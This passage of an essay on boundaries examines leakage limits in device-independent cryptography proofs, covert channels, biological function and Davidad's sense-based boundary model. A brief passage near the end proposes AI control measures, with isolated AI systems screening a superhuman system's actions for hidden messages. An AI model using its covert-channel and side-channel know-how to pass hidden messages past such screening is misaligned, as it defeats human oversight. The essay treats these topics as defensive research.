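Even with a small δ, the devices can leak nearly all their answers. Suppose δ is one in a thousand and there are a million rounds. The devices could send the eavesdropper nothing in most rounds but, in one round in a thousand on average, send a copy of all their past answers. The chance that this happens at least once in the last 10,000 rounds is more than 99.99%, and it would give the eavesdropper at least the first 99% of the answers. Tan therefore also limits how much a single leak can carry, for example by assuming that it comes from a memory of five bits or that it has limited energy. Averaging Critch's formulas over time can hide the same kind of leak.

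With both limits in place, Alice and Bob can make up for the leak by shortening their key. Tan's proof subtracts twice the entropy of the leaked signals from the uncertainty the eavesdropper would have about the answers without the leak. If the leaked signals are ordinary data rather than quantum states, subtracting the entropy once is enough.

The form of the leak matters as well as its size. In one version of the model, a device leaks completely in one round out of 1,000 and not at all in the others, which hardly affects the secrecy that Tan could prove. In the other version, a device may emit a faint quantum signal in every round, such as a light pulse that a detector would find empty 999 times in 1,000. Tan could prove little secrecy in this case, but attributes part of the loss to the method of proof.

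Zapatero and Curty (2026) observe in *Device-independent quantum cryptography with input leakage* that anyone who drops the assumption of zero leakage has to describe the leak to some extent. They treat it as a noisy channel that reveals part of the questions. Needing this description is the main weakness of all such proofs as a model for boundaries. Alice and Bob can test whether their devices pass the 75% mark, but this test doesn't measure how much is leaking, so they need an independent reason to believe any assumed limit on the leak. Tan notes that even a limit on the number of leaked quantum bits is hard to justify for light, because the number of photons in a pulse has no fixed maximum.

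Tan answers that any allowance for leaks is an improvement, because the proofs then cover strictly more situations than those that assume zero leakage. Some limit on leakage is also unavoidable. *Prepare-and-measure quantum key distribution from a bound on information leakage* (2026) points out that no protocol can protect a key if a device copies it to an adversary. In the method it describes, Alice's device has to send information out to work, so the limit applies to everything that leaves her laboratory, both the intended signal and any side channel. In the oblivious transfer protocol, what the users publish also counts as leakage. Bob's test answers and his decision whether to continue can reveal up to three bits per test, plus one.

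### Intended paths and natural functions

If everything that leaves the laboratory is limited, there is no need to ask which signals were intended. Lampson's definition of "covert" depends on what was intended, and later definitions depend on a security policy, so they require someone to have designed the system or written the policy.

The architect of Emmy's room presumably meant people to pass through the door and not heat through the wall. Her body has no architect, so the natural substitute for the architect's intention is biological function. Many philosophers of biology hold that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive.

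On this view, a baby's cry is a legitimate channel, since selection probably favoured crying because parents respond to it. The carbon dioxide in Emmy's breath is more like a side channel, because a mosquito in her room uses it to find her, but people didn't evolve to breathe out for that purpose. This comparison doesn't appear in the sources on membranes or covert channels. It is an inference from the distinction both fields make between a thing's function and its other effects.

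Function can also help with a puzzle that a commenter raised under the post about safety. A cell generally lets viruses in, just as it lets in nutrients, so they don't have to force their way through its membrane. The commenter couldn't see how to distinguish the two cases without referring to the cell's preferences. Evolutionary history distinguishes them, because selection favoured the cell's gates for bringing in nutrients, and viruses exploit those gates.

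But natural selection gives traits purposes without prohibiting anything, so no rule forbids Emmy to give off carbon dioxide. The nearest equivalent to a prohibition is a trait that selection favoured because it hides something, such as colouring that makes a moth look like bark. A moth that shows up against the bark is leaking information that its colouring evolved to conceal. Selection favoured neither sending nor hiding most of what escapes from a body.

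Judging boundary crossings by evolutionary history can also give the wrong answer in new circumstances. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* pointed out that a surgeon crosses a patient's boundary for good reason, and a reply added that there is no conflict if the patient has consented. A policy can allow for this because the patient can authorize the operation, but evolutionary history can't, since no part of the body evolved to let in a scalpel. A cell assembled from scratch in a laboratory would have no evolutionary history, though its makers could say what its parts are for.

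Davidad, an AI safety researcher, suggested another substitute for a policy, which is what normally happens, in reply to a list of test cases under the post about safety. He would model a person as someone whom the world affects only through her senses. An action pierces her boundary if it makes this model predict worse than a model that also allows influences to bypass her senses. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce it, even if it distracts her, but a sound loud enough to injure her does. Enclosing her house in concrete probably does too, because the model includes the assumption that people can walk out into the street. Destroying her sources of food almost certainly doesn't pierce it.

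This rule needs no designer, but it treats whatever is common as legitimate. Davidad was unsure about advertising, where the established practices are already bad, and called it a weak point of the concept. A new kind of manipulation would also count as legitimate under the rule once enough people had used it.

### Attacks through the official inputs

Suppose Emmy's walls let nothing through, and the only way to reach her is by telephone. Her rival calls, pretends to be her lawyer and persuades her to refuse the offer. He has influenced her entirely through her hearing, so infiltration in Critch's sense is zero.

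A commenter on Lakin's 2023 post raised this objection, writing that it is not much help to be assured that "you can only get hijacked through the attack surface" and not through an unnoticed side channel. An attack surface is the set of places where a system accepts input. Lakin agreed and hoped to address the problem in a later proposal.

The commenter added that some attacks don't pass through any channel in a recognizable form. Someone who reasons carefully about a dangerous environment might work out a harmful idea from clues, much as if she had written a Trojan horse and run it on her own computer. The commenter saw only one practical defence, living inside a "blind" computation that contains only safe things and takes no input until its occupant is ready. Even this defence depends on the outside world to keep the computer running.

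The objection applies to every definition of a boundary that counts only what bypasses the senses, but those definitions can still be useful. If Emmy knows that every influence on her comes through the telephone, she can record her calls, ring her lawyer back to check, or ask a friend to listen in. If influences could also come through the walls, she wouldn't know where to look.

Davidad, who was concerned with protecting people from AI systems, accepted that the concept needs additional rules against psychological harm. One suggestion was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Isolated human-level AI systems would examine each proposed action and reject any that someone could interpret as a meaningful message.

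Lampson's problem doesn't have this gap, because masking covers legitimate channels as well as covert ones. The equivalent for Emmy would be to have someone else decide everything she hears. A tax program still works well when its customer controls its outputs, but Emmy needs to hear things she couldn't have specified in advance, and whoever chose them for her would have more power over her than her rival has.
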